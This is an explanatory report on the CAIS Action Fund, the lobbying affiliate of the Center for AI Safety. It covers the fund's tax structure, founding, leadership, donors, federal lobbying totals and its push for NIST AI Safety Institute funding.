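# The CAIS Action Fund: the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety

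## What is the CAIS Action Fund, and why is it separate from the Center for AI Safety?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Inc. (the Action Fund) is an American nonprofit that lobbies legislators on artificial intelligence. It dates from July 2023 and is the advocacy affiliate of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research charity in San Francisco. On its website, the Action Fund describes itself as nonpartisan and lists four priorities: American leadership in making AI chips, the security of computing power, preventing malicious use of AI, and American leadership in global cooperation on safe AI. It has asked Congress to fund federal work on AI safety and co-sponsored a contested California bill. Since 2025, it has campaigned mainly on securing AI chips.

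CAIS is older and larger than the Action Fund. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, founded it with Oliver Zhang in 2022. Its tax return for that year, republished in Intellispect's profile *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, dates its formation to April. In its first months, CAIS held a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, started a fellowship for philosophers, and ran a competition in detecting trojans, which are hidden behaviours deliberately planted in a model.

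Much of CAIS's work is "field-building", which means drawing people into AI safety and giving them the means to work on it. Since February 2023 it has given outside researchers free use of a computing cluster. By the end of 2024 the cluster had supported around 350 researchers and 109 papers, according to the annual review by the Center for AI Safety (2024). CAIS's own research includes tests for AI models, such as a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking.

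Outside the field, CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement it published in May 2023, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI professors and the heads of major AI companies signed it. The Center for AI Safety (2023) reported in its review of the year that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the statement directly and that the president of the European Commission quoted it in full in a major speech.

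The statement named no bill and asked for no vote. That matters because American tax law limits how much a charity may lobby, meaning try to influence legislation. A charity can warn the public about AI or answer a federal agency's request for comments on regulation, as CAIS did in 2023, while using little or none of its lobbying allowance. The Action Fund took on work that does count as lobbying, namely asking Congress for appropriations (the yearly laws that set what federal agencies may spend) and working to pass a state bill.

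### The two tax statuses

CAIS and the Action Fund are both generally exempt from income tax, CAIS under section 501(c)(3) of the Internal Revenue Code and the Action Fund under section 501(c)(4). *The Connection* (Schadler and Ratliff, 2024), a legal guide from the advocacy association Alliance for Justice, explains how the two types of organization differ in what they may do and what they can offer donors.

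| | 501(c)(3) public charity (CAIS) | 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation (the Action Fund) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Limited | No limit |
| Election campaigns for or against candidates | Barred | Allowed as a secondary activity |
| Gifts | Generally tax-deductible for the donor | Not deductible as charitable gifts |
| Donors' names | Generally private | Generally private |

The deduction explains the rest of the table. When a donor deducts a gift, the Treasury in effect pays part of it, and Congress has chosen not to fund substantial lobbying this way. For a donor who deducts at 35 per cent, a gift of $100,000 to CAIS costs about $65,000. The same gift to the Action Fund costs the full $100,000, so the tradeoff for the Action Fund's freedom to lobby is that money is harder to raise.

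The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1983, in *Regan v. Taxation With Representation*. A group that wanted to lobby with deductible gifts argued that the limit on lobbying by charities violated its right to speak. The Court disagreed, holding that the government need not subsidise speech, and noted that the group could lobby through a separate 501(c)(4), the same kind of organisation as the Action Fund. In a concurring opinion quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Affiliated Organizations*, Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that the limit was constitutional only because charities could still lobby through an affiliate. He thought the First Amendment problems would be "insurmountable" if the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) tried to restrict a charity's control over its affiliate's lobbying.

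The Action Fund can campaign in elections, but it does not appear to have done so in 2024. It answered no to the question about political campaign activity on its tax return for that year, according to data published by Siviq.

### What CAIS could spend on lobbying by itself

The law allows charities to do some lobbying, so whether CAIS needed a second organisation depends on how that lobbying is measured. By default, lobbying must be an insubstantial part of a charity's activities, a standard that has no dollar figure. A charity can instead file the one-page Form 5768 to choose the section 501(h) expenditure test, which sets a dollar limit. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives that limit as 20 per cent of the first $500,000 the charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of everything above that, up to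 a ceiling of $1 million.

CAIS reported total spending of about $7.16 million in 2024. Applying the scale to that sum gives:

- 20% of the first $500,000 = $100,000
- 15% of the next $500,000 = $75,000
- 10% of the next $500,000 = $50,000
- 5% of the remaining $5,660,000 = $283,000
- **Total: $508,000**

That is about 7 per cent of the budget. The share shrinks as a charity spends more, and the $1 million ceiling applies once spending reaches $17 million.

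CAIS's actual allowance would be a little lower, because it isn't based on quite all of the organization's spending. The calculation excludes investment management, unrelated businesses and certain fundraising costs, according to the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election*. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators (Political Law Briefing, 2026). For CAIS that would be $127,000.

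All of this applies only if CAIS has elected to use the expenditure test. Schedule C of its Form 990, the annual financial return for nonprofits, would show whether it has. Charities that have made the election fill in Part II-A, and those that haven't fill in Part II-B. Without the election, CAIS would be under the vaguer default standard, and the $508,000 would be only a rough guide to how much a charity of its size can safely spend on lobbying.

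A charity that exceeds the limit pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and it may lose its exemption if it lobbies excessively over a four-year period. If CAIS had spent $1 million on lobbying in 2024 under the expenditure test, it would have exceeded its limit by $492,000 and owed $123,000 in tax.

Without the Action Fund, the limit would have constrained CAIS's lobbying by 2024. The Action Fund's 2024 return lists $501,237 in fees for outside lobbying alone. If CAIS had paid those fees itself, it would have had less than $7,000 of its allowance left for its own staff's lobbying.

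But the 2024 figures weren't available when the Action Fund was formed, so the last full year before that is a better test. CAIS spent $816,760 in 2022. On the same scale, its allowance would have been $100,000 plus 15 per cent of $316,760, or about $147,500. That might pay for a lobbyist, but not for a sustained campaign in both Washington and Sacramento. CAIS was growing fast, and its allowance would have grown too, but by only 5 cents for each dollar of spending above $1.5 million.

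Schadler and Ratliff caution that a second organisation adds cost and paperwork, and may not be worth it for a single campaign. It makes more sense when the lobbying is meant to last, and the Action Fund described advocacy and lobbying as key programmes in its first return. The Action Fund's lobbying also does not count against the charity's own lobbying allowance, as long as the two organisations really are separate.

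### What the pair must keep apart

"Separate" has a narrow meaning here. Federal tax law does not normally attribute one nonprofit corporation's lobbying to another, even if their boards overlap or are identical. The IRS focuses on money instead. *Affiliations Among Political, Lobbying and Educational Organizations*, a training text by Thomas and Kindell that the IRS issued in 2000, gives the conditions under which the agency will treat a charity and its lobbying affiliate as separate. The affiliate must be a separate legal entity with its own records and bank accounts. If the two organisations share paid officers or employees, they must divide those people's time according to the work done for each. They must also split the cost of other shared goods and services reasonably.

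These rules are meant to stop tax-deductible gifts from funding unlimited lobbying. A charity could subsidize its affiliate by transferring money directly, but also by providing free office space or paying a lawyer who spends half the week on the affiliate's bill. Schadler and Ratliff advise putting the cost-sharing agreement in writing, keeping time sheets and having the affiliate repay the charity within 30 to 60 days. They add that the affiliate should overpay when in doubt. Payments from the 501(c)(4) to the charity pose no significant legal risk, but payments in the other direction can endanger the charity's tax exemption.

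The charity can still make grants to the affiliate. Charities usually restrict such grants to charitable uses, such as research or public education, so that the affiliate cannot spend the money on lobbying. A charity may also make grants for lobbying, but these count toward its own lobbying limit.

Within those bounds, the two can share officers and offices and use similar names and logos, and one can employ everyone who works for the other. Schadler and Ratliff see little risk even in identical boards, as long as the affiliate lobbies but stays out of elections and each board meets separately and keeps its own minutes. If the affiliate takes part in elections, they advise more separation, ideally with most of the charity's directors sitting only on the charity's board.

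CAIS and the Action Fund use this latitude freely. Hendrycks has been president of both, and the Action Fund listed CAIS's web address as its own on its 2024 return. Sharing a website poses little problem for lobbying, but it would be risky for CAIS if the Action Fund campaigned in an election. The IRS has ruled against a charity whose affiliate posted campaign material on its own pages of the charity's website. The IRS attributed that material to the charity, even though the affiliate paid its share of the costs.

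On its 2024 return, the Action Fund said that it was not related to any other entity, but also that it was included in consolidated audited accounts, which combine the books of two or more organisations. The other organisation is presumably CAIS. Both answers may be correct. Form 990 defines "related" in terms of control, and a charity and a 501(c)(4) that operate independently, with no third body controlling them, do not meet that definition. Accountants use a separate test to decide when to combine two sets of books, but it also depends largely on control, so the two answers are hard to reconcile.

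Organisations that answer yes to the question about related entities must complete Schedule R, which covers dealings between them and exists mainly to show outsiders how they divide their expenses. Organisations that answer no don't have to complete it. Without the schedule, outsiders have less evidence of whether the Action Fund pays its full share of common costs.

### When the Action Fund began

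The sources give three different years for the founding of the Action Fund: 2022, 2023 and 2024. The documents from the time support 2023.

The Action Fund wrote in its first tax return, whose text appears in Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc*, that it had "recently formed in July 2023" and was obtaining 501(c)(4) status and raising money. InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, a profile on a site that tracks advocacy groups, cites an IRS letter of September 2023 confirming that status. The Action Fund's registration as a federal lobbying organisation took effect on 11 September 2023 and requires it to file quarterly Lobbying Disclosure Act reports listing its lobbying spending, the issues and bills it worked on, and the names of its lobbyists. It hired its executive director, Varun Krovi, that same month.

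It was a small operation at first. At the end of 2023 it had two employees and had spent $139,139, and CAIS left it out of its review of that year altogether. It was already at work in Washington, however. Krovi appears as a representative of the Action Fund on the guest list in Washington AI Network's *Haippy Hour Welcomes NAIAC Members to Washington* (2024), an account of a reception that February. By May the Action Fund was a public sponsor of SB 1047, a California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest AI models. In California a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes or backs it and works for its passage, while the legislator who carries it is the author. (In Congress the sponsor is the legislator, which makes the California usage easy to misread.)

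The formal launch came only after all this, at a reception on Capitol Hill on 24 July 2024. Washington AI Network's *Center for AI Safety hosts DC launch event* (2024) puts the attendance at more than 100. Krovi welcomed the guests and introduced French Hill, a Republican congressman from Arkansas, who gave the opening remarks. Pamela Brown of CNN then interviewed Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, about how Congress should approach AI. A panel followed with Hendrycks and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who sat on CAIS's board. The guests included four Democratic members of the House and the chiefs of staff to three Democratic senators. The published list of notable guests includes no sitting Republican member of Congress apart from Hill.

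The date 2024 very likely comes from this reception. CAIS's review of that year says "we launched the CAIS Action Fund" in 2024, which could be mistaken for a founding date, but it also describes the July event as the formal Washington launch of both CAIS and the Action Fund. CAIS was by then more than two years old and had published its extinction statement the year before, so "launch" can only mean a public debut in the capital. Audioboom's recording of the evening, *Sen. Brian Schatz, Rep. French Hill, Center for AI Safety (CAIS)* (2024), also bills it as the Washington launch of CAIS and does not mention a new organisation. The review's loose wording is understandable, since 2024 was the first year in which the Action Fund had much work to report.

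The 2022 founding date seems to come from confusing the Action Fund with its parent, CAIS. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, an entry in an online database, gives 2022, but its own note on Hendrycks dates CAIS to that year and the Action Fund to July 2023. The entry also places the headquarters in Washington, whereas the Action Fund's tax returns give an address in San Francisco. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*, a profile that draws on the tax filings, gives the correct founding year.

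## Who runs the Action Fund, and where does its money come from?

Varun Krovi has run the Action Fund as its full-time executive director since September 2023. Dan Hendrycks was its unpaid president in 2023 and 2024, the two years for which tax returns are available. Its largest known donor is Jaan Tallinn, the Skype engineer who sat on CAIS's board. In 2024 it had four employees and spent nearly three-quarters of its budget on outside firms and contractors.

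### Officers and board

Five people served as officers or directors in 2023, according to the return republished by Intellispect. Krovi worked full time and earned $80,208. The Action Fund did not pay the other four. Hendrycks worked five hours a week as president, Bri Treece worked fifteen as secretary, and Kelsey Lawler worked five as treasurer. Anthony Barrett, who replaced Lawler in December, worked one hour a week.

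Treece was also chief operating officer of CAIS, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*. If CAIS was paying Treece for the fifteen hours a week spent on the Action Fund, the Action Fund should have repaid it. The 2023 return shows no obvious repayment, although $12,915 of spending falls outside the categories that Intellispect reproduces. Treece may instead have volunteered the time on top of the CAIS job.

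The 2024 return lists only Krovi, Hendrycks and Nathan Calvin, a staff lawyer. Form 990 must list everyone who was an officer or director at any point in the year, so Treece and Barrett had presumably left by the end of 2023. Barrett would then have been treasurer for a month at most. It is unclear who took over as secretary and treasurer.

By then the board had two voting members, almost certainly Krovi and Hendrycks, and the Action Fund counted one of them as independent. That must be Hendrycks, since Krovi was on the payroll. Under the form's definition, a director is independent only if neither the organisation nor a related one pays them as an officer or employee. CAIS paid Hendrycks $119,465 in 2022. If CAIS was still paying him in 2024, the Action Fund had an independent director only because it had answered that it was not related to any other entity.

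A board this small also has trouble checking pay. The Action Fund's policy requires a "disinterested board" to approve the compensation of its officers and key employees. Krovi could hardly vote on his own pay, which leaves only Hendrycks to approve it. The Action Fund says on its 2024 return that it negotiated Krovi's contract at arm's length before he started work, when he had no influence over it, and that management looked at pay for similar jobs elsewhere.

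Hendrycks has a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, and his main job is running CAIS. He has also advised Elon Musk's AI company xAI on safety since 2023, for a salary of $1 and no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's biography on a Singapore government website. (His outside business interests became an issue in the fight over SB 1047.)

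In June 2026 CAIS appointed its own president, Devin Kim, an early xAI employee. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), still describes Hendrycks as executive director of CAIS. It doesn't mention the Action Fund, so Kim's appointment isn't evidence that Hendrycks has left his post there.

### Krovi and the policy staff

Krovi came to the Action Fund from Congress, where he had been a chief of staff. The CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team* page credits him with more than 15 years in policy and advocacy, and with a key role in shaping NIST's Risk Management Framework and the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. This is his employer's account, and it gives no details. The experience it describes does fit the job, since NIST funding and AI chips became the Action Fund's two main federal causes.

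Krovi received $293,975 in 2024: $274,168 in salary, $10,972 in deferred pay and $8,835 in benefits. He received $80,208 in 2023, which is about three and a half months' pay at the 2024 salary, so the increase probably wasn't a raise. Siviq puts him in the 95th percentile for top officers at 501(c)(4) organisations of roughly the same size. The comparison is rough because the group includes organisations in Louisville, Kentucky, and Rockford, Michigan, where someone with his background would presumably earn less than in Washington.

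Calvin was senior policy counsel and received $132,280 in 2024. He had studied law and public policy at Stanford and worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee. He led the Action Fund's work on SB 1047 with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, and with Encode, another AI advocacy group. He later joined Encode, where he is now general counsel and vice president of state affairs, according to Encode's *Nathan Calvin*. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Nathan Calvin*, he became a central figure there behind SB 53, California's later transparency law for frontier AI companies, and led Encode's scrutiny of OpenAI's restructuring.

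Brian McGrail followed the same route. In November 2025 he was policy lead and senior counsel at the Action Fund, according to *Brian McGrail*, a speaker's biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He had previously advised the deputy secretary of commerce on critical technologies and national security. That experience was useful to a group lobbying on chips, because the Commerce Department administers chip export controls. By August 2026 he had left, and Encode's *Brian McGrail* gives his new post as senior policy counsel.

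In November 2026, Krovi was the only person listed on the Action Fund's team page. The fund may employ people it doesn't list, but both policy lawyers named here now work for Encode.

### Income and spending

The Action Fund's first return covers only about half a year, so its growth in 2024 looks steeper than it was.

| | 2023 (from July) | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
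| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Surplus | $579,731 | $1,182,391 |
| Total assets | $607,985 | $1,890,527 |
| Net assets | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |

Krovi signed the 2024 return on 17 November 2025. If the Action Fund follows the same schedule, the IRS will not receive its 2025 figures until late 2026, and the public may wait longer to see them.

All of the Action Fund's revenue in 2023 came from gifts. In 2024, all but $44,787 came from gifts, and the rest was investment income. It held nearly all its assets in cash. Its net assets at the end of 2024 would have covered about nine months of spending at that year's rate.

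| Spending in 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Other outside services | $765,098 | 32% |
| Staff pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $570,202 | 24% |
| Outside lobbying | $501,237 | 21% |
| Legal fees | $476,914 | 20% |
| Everything else | $81,311 | 3% |

The Action Fund made no grants and spent $164 on advertising, though a contractor could have bought advertising on its behalf. It classed 95 per cent of its legal fees as programme costs, not management. That suggests its outside lawyers worked mostly on policy, perhaps drafting or analysing bills, rather than on the organisation's own affairs. So the amount listed as lobbying probably understates what it spent trying to change the law.

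The largest and least informative item is "other" services, which can include consultants, public relations firms or staff borrowed from another organisation. Filers are supposed to break this item down in Schedule O, the form's section for explanations, when it exceeds a tenth of total spending. It was almost a third, but all five explanations in the published Schedule O concern governance and access to documents. The item may also include the cost of the July 2024 reception on Capitol Hill, because the Action Fund reported nothing under conferences and meetings. The reception was also a launch for CAIS, so CAIS may have paid for it instead.

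The Action Fund also reported on its return that no contractor had received more than $100,000. This is hard to believe, because it had incurred about $1.76 million in fees for lobbying, legal, accounting and other services. Keeping every contractor within that limit would have taken about 18 contractors, at least six of them for lobbying. This is possible, but a mistake on the form seems more likely. The mistake would matter because organisations are supposed to name their five highest-paid contractors above that threshold.

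### The known donors

Organisations list their larger donors, generally those who gave $5,000 or more, in Schedule B of Form 990. Charities must give the IRS these donors' names, but since 2020 a 501(c)(4) has been able to leave them out if it keeps them in its own records. Neither type of organisation has to make the names public, and every donor field in Siviq's copy of the Action Fund's return reads "restricted".

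Donors can still identify themselves, as Tallinn does. He gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a self-described "virtual fund" that collects applications, has independent assessors evaluate them and publishes the resulting recommendations. Its table lists four grants to the Action Fund with Tallinn as the source, alongside his grants to CAIS.

| Grant round | Action Fund | CAIS |
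|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $420,000 | $909,000 |
| Initiative Committee, 2024 | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Main round, 2024 | $1,621,000 | $1,146,000 |
| Main round, 2025 | $772,000 | $289,000 |
| **Total** | **$3,813,000** | **$3,644,000** |

Over these rounds, Tallinn gave slightly more to the lobbying group than to the much larger charity. All four grants to the Action Fund were for general support, so it could spend the money on lobbying. His 2024 money for CAIS included $300,000 earmarked for research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls. He was therefore funding chip-related policy research at the charity before chips became the Action Fund's main campaign.

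The Action Fund took in $4.25 million in gifts in 2023 and 2024 together. Tallinn supplied 72 per cent of that if the first three grants arrived by the end of 2024, or 33 per cent if the $1,621,000 came only in 2025. At least $1.2 million came from donors whom the returns don't identify. There were probably few of them, as the Action Fund spent only $25,176 on fundraising in 2024 to bring in $3.5 million.

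Tallinn's support has since fallen. The $772,000 from 2025 would cover about a third of a year's spending at the 2024 rate, and the main round of 2026 includes a grant for CAIS but none for the Action Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned three themed rounds for 2026, and the Action Fund may still receive a grant from one of those. Otherwise it must find other donors, draw down its reserve or shrink.

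CAIS has had a broader set of backers. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which compiles grants from tax filings, lists nine for 2023 and 2024, including the OpenAI Foundation, which gave $333,333 for safety research. By far the largest was Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, which gave $9.2 million in 2023. But Open Philanthropy, which advised Good Ventures on its giving, was already ending its support. Its *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) records a final grant of $1,866,559 to the charity, not the Action Fund, meant to keep CAIS going for about a year.

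Tax filings can also name an intermediary instead of the original donor. Cause IQ lists a $909,000 gift to CAIS from Founders Pledge, a charity that passes on other people's donations. The amount exactly matches Tallinn's grant from the second half of 2023, so the money is very likely his.

### Money between the two organisations

The Action Fund made no grants in either year, to CAIS or anyone else. It may have paid CAIS for staff or services, and such payments would most likely be reported under "other outside services".

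It is unclear whether CAIS has given money to the Action Fund. The Action Fund reported no gifts from related organisations in 2023 or 2024, but it does not consider CAIS related, so it would have recorded any gift from CAIS under general contributions. CAIS's own tax return would be better evidence. Schedule I lists a charity's grants of more than $5,000 to other American organisations, and a grant to the Action Fund should appear there by name. Schedule R would help only if CAIS considered the two organisations related.

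The Action Fund's audited accounts for 2024 include $98,798 in donated services and facilities, which Form 990 leaves out of revenue and expenses. The donor is not named. It could be a law firm working without charge, or CAIS lending staff and office space. The Action Fund paid only $17,540 for premises that year, although it had four employees and an address in San Francisco's financial district. If CAIS was the donor, this could be the kind of subsidy that the rules on separation are meant to prevent.

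## How much does it report spending on federal lobbying?

The Action Fund reported spending $270,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and $310,000 in 2025. Some sources give higher totals of $490,000 and $420,000, but these add fees that the Action Fund's own figures should already include.

The 2024 figure appears on OpenSecrets, a site that tracks money in American politics. It is about 11 per cent of the $2,394,762 the Action Fund spent that year. The share is small for an organisation set up to lobby, partly because federal law defines lobbying narrowly.

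No comparable total is available for 2023, but the Action Fund's federal lobbying spending that year must have been below $139,139, its total spending. The 2026 total won't be available until the fourth-quarter report, which is due in January 2027.

### How the reports work

Organisations with their own lobbyists report their lobbying expenses each quarter. The Action Fund registered as its own client, so it reports this way. Any lobbying firm it hires files a separate quarterly report, which names the Action Fund as the client and gives the firm's income from it.

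Filers round these sums to the nearest $10,000, so each quarterly figure can be off by up to $5,000 and a year's total by up to $20,000. The Action Fund's actual spending in 2024 could be from about $250,000 to $290,000. It reported spending an average of $67,500 a quarter in 2024 and $77,500 in 2025, though the annual totals do not show which quarters had the highest spending.

Each report gives a single sum for the quarter, however many issues and bills it lists, so the totals don't show how much the Action Fund spent lobbying on NIST funding and how much on AI chips.

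Other organisations' reports are also easy to mistake for the Action Fund's. The Center for AI Policy, another AI safety group, registered two months after the Action Fund, also from California, and used almost the same words to describe itself as a nonprofit with a "social welfare purpose". Searches also return the American Security Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI Action, whose *Lobbying Report* (2025) lists an address on Massachusetts Avenue in Washington. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) on chip bills comes from another registrant, in Dover, Delaware. The Action Fund files from San Francisco, and its registrant number in the federal database is 401107938.

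### Why the totals conflict

The higher totals come from a database that adds the income reported by outside firms to the Action Fund's own expenses. In 2024, the firms were Akin Gump, a large law and lobbying firm, and Michael Best, a smaller one.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the Action Fund | $270,000 | $310,000 |
| Reported by outside firms | $220,000 (Akin Gump $160,000, Michael Best $60,000) | $110,000 |
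| Sum of the two | $490,000 | $420,000 |

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires an organisation that lobbies on its own behalf to estimate its total lobbying expenses each quarter, including fees paid to lobbying firms. When Akin Gump reports $160,000 in income from the Action Fund, the Action Fund's expenses should already include that amount, so adding the two figures counts it twice.

The Action Fund's lobbying spending rose by 15 per cent in 2025 according to its own figures, but fell by 14 per cent according to the combined figures.

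The Action Fund may not have followed the rule in 2024. If its $270,000 included the $220,000 in fees, only $50,000 was left for its own staff's lobbying. Krovi received $293,975 that year. The Act generally counts an employee as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time for the organisation on lobbying over a three-month period, and an organisation has to register only if it employs at least one such person. A fifth of Krovi's pay is about $59,000, which is more than the remaining $50,000 even before adding any office costs or time from the other three employees.

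Rounding could account for that gap, since the firms' figures are rounded too. But the Action Fund may have mistakenly reported only its in-house costs. In that case, $270,000 would be a little under half of what it spent on staff, which is plausible for a lobbying group, and its federal lobbying in 2024 would have cost about $490,000, or 20 per cent of its spending.

Still, $270,000 is the better figure to cite because the Action Fund reported it, and the higher figure is right only if the Action Fund filled in its reports incorrectly. If it followed the rule, its in-house lobbying spending rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to $200,000 in 2025 while its outside fees halved, which would mean its own staff took over much of the work.

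### What the figures leave out

The Action Fund's 2024 tax return lists $501,237 in outside lobbying fees, more than either federal total for that year. The two outside firms' federal reports account for only $220,000 of it. Much of the remaining $281,000 presumably paid for lobbying in California, where the Action Fund was sponsoring SB 1047. The federal reports would not include that work because the federal Act does not cover lobbying of state legislatures.

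ProPublica warns that federal lobbying reports sometimes include money spent on lobbying state governments or on other legal work. Some organisations can legitimately include state lobbying because they are allowed to report under the tax code's broader definition, which covers state bills and appeals to the public. The Action Fund almost certainly did not use that definition in 2024, because its outside fees alone would then have pushed the total past $500,000.

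The Act also leaves out much of an advocacy group's work in Washington. Testifying before a congressional committee does not count as a lobbying contact, and neither does giving a speech, publishing an article or answering an agency's public request for comments. Research counts if the organisation does it to prepare for a meeting with an official, but not if it is meant for general readers.

This matters for the Action Fund because it describes much of its work in these terms. Its first tax return listed workshops, conferences, and research on AI safety and policy among its key programmes. On its website, it says that it convenes lawmakers, business leaders, national security experts and engineers to raise awareness of AI's risks to national security. Such an event may do more to win over a member of Congress than a meeting in their office, yet most of its cost could stay out of the lobbying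 reports.

The Action Fund's legal fees are harder to classify. A lawyer's work on a bill counts as federal lobbying if it supports contacts with federal officials, but not if the bill is before the California legislature or the advice has another purpose. The published figures don't show how the fees divide between these kinds of work.

Organisations with in-house lobbyists don't have to report their lobbying if they spend less than a threshold, which ProPublica puts at $13,000 a quarter and which rises with inflation. The Action Fund's quarterly average is several times that, but some of its smaller allies and opponents may fall below it.

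### How it compares with other lobbies

The Action Fund averaged $77,500 a quarter in 2025, about as much as the Center for AI Policy spent. The Center for AI Policy reported $77,591 for the first quarter of 2025 and $74,165 for the second, according to Legis1, a service that summarises lobbying reports. It had three lobbyists and hired no outside firms, so its figures do not have the double-counting problem.

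Legis1's totals for longer periods are less reliable than the quarterly figures. It puts the group's spending from late 2023 to early 2025 at $483,720 over nine reports, but attributes $531,720 over eight reports to one of the group's lobbyists, whose share can't exceed the group's total.

AI companies spend far more. Anthropic's reports for 2025, as compiled by Legilist, add up to $3.13 million, about ten times the Action Fund's total. That sum counts only the amended version of Anthropic's second-quarter report. In the first quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, five times what the Action Fund spent in all of 2025.

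These companies lobby on many subjects that the Action Fund does not, so the ratios overstate the imbalance on any one bill. But they also lobby on some of the same subjects. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists NIST and export controls among Anthropic's topics for the third quarter of 2025. In the same quarter, Nvidia lobbied on export control reform and its rival AMD on the Chip Security Act, a bill to track exported AI chips. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $1.3 million that quarter on AI, digital assets, tax and other matters, about 17 times the Action Fund's quarterly average.

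Groups with larger lobbying budgets do not always oppose the Action Fund. Anthropic, for example, has called for tighter chip controls, so its lobbying on that issue may help the Action Fund more than it hurts. The number of people seeking the same officials' attention is a better measure of the Action Fund's difficulty. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) found that more than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI issues at least once in 2025, an increase of nearly 170 per cent in three years.

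That count is broad because Public Citizen included people who lobbied on data centres or self-driving vehicles, and counted a lobbyist who mentioned AI in one report all year the same as one who worked on nothing else. Keyword searches of the reports can also mislead. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the newsletter writer cainhillier searched for lobbying on whether federal law should override state AI rules, and nearly all the earlier reports that turned up concerned financial institutions. The same analysis still concluded that big technology companies dominate the flow of information to members of Congress and their staff.

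Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Outside firms reported receiving $110,000 from the Action Fund, less than a tenth of 1 per cent of that sum. The comparison is approximate because a firm reports one quarterly fee per client, however many subjects it covers.

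*K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reported more than $53 million in AI lobbying revenue for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent on a year earlier, with more than 100 organisations hiring lobbyists for the first time. That growth rate implies about $39 million for early 2025, more than the $37.2 million that Bloomberg Government called a record at the end of that year. The two analyses probably counted differently, so comparing their totals is not a reliable way to measure growth. On either count, the Action Fund is a very small client among many.

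## What did it ask Congress to fund at NIST and the AI Safety Institute?

The Action Fund's best-documented early work in Washington was seeking money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. NIST houses a small body that tests advanced AI models, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

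In 2024 the Action Fund and CAIS backed requests for $10 million to set up the institute and an extra $47.7 million for NIST's AI work as a whole. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute but did not grant the $47.7 million. CAIS credits the Action Fund with winning the $10 million. The timing is consistent with that claim, but only CAIS's own account links the Action Fund to the letter that requested the money.

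### How an outside group asks for money

Congress funds agencies by fiscal year, which starts on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends. Each agency first sends Congress a request. Outside groups then write to the appropriations committees, often to support a figure that the agency has already justified. NIST sent its fiscal 2025 request, which included the $47.7 million, in March 2024.

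Members of Congress also write to the committees, since most of them don't sit on the subcommittee that drafts the bill. An advocacy group can draft these letters and recruit the signatories without its name appearing anywhere, so its role is hard to verify afterwards.

The House and Senate each have a subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies that handles NIST's funding. Each subcommittee writes a bill that sets totals for large accounts and a statement explaining how agencies should divide them. The two chambers then agree on a final version of both, and the president signs the bill into law.

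The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $81 billion in all. The institute's $10 million would be roughly one dollar in every 8,000, and an item that small can easily go unnoticed.

### Who won the $10 million?

The Commerce Department announced the institute in November 2023, a month after fiscal 2024 began. Congress had not yet finished that year's spending bills, so it could still add money for the institute.

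Four senators asked the leaders of the Senate subcommittee for $10 million to establish the institute, in a letter dated 5 January 2024 and published by the Office of Senator Todd Young (2024). Young and Mike Rounds are Republicans, and Martin Heinrich and Maria Cantwell are Democrats. They expected NIST to hire experts in evaluating AI capabilities and in red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The money would also support a joint research centre and a consortium of outside organisations. Two days later, congressional leaders agreed on funding the government for the rest of the year, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024).

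Six House members, three from each party, sent a companion letter led by Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. Stevens' office announced it on 22 February in *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). The passage quoted in the announcement matches the Senate letter word for word, so the two letters probably began as one draft.

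The bill included the funding by 7 March. In *Young, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2024), the four senators welcomed it that day and pointed to their own letter.

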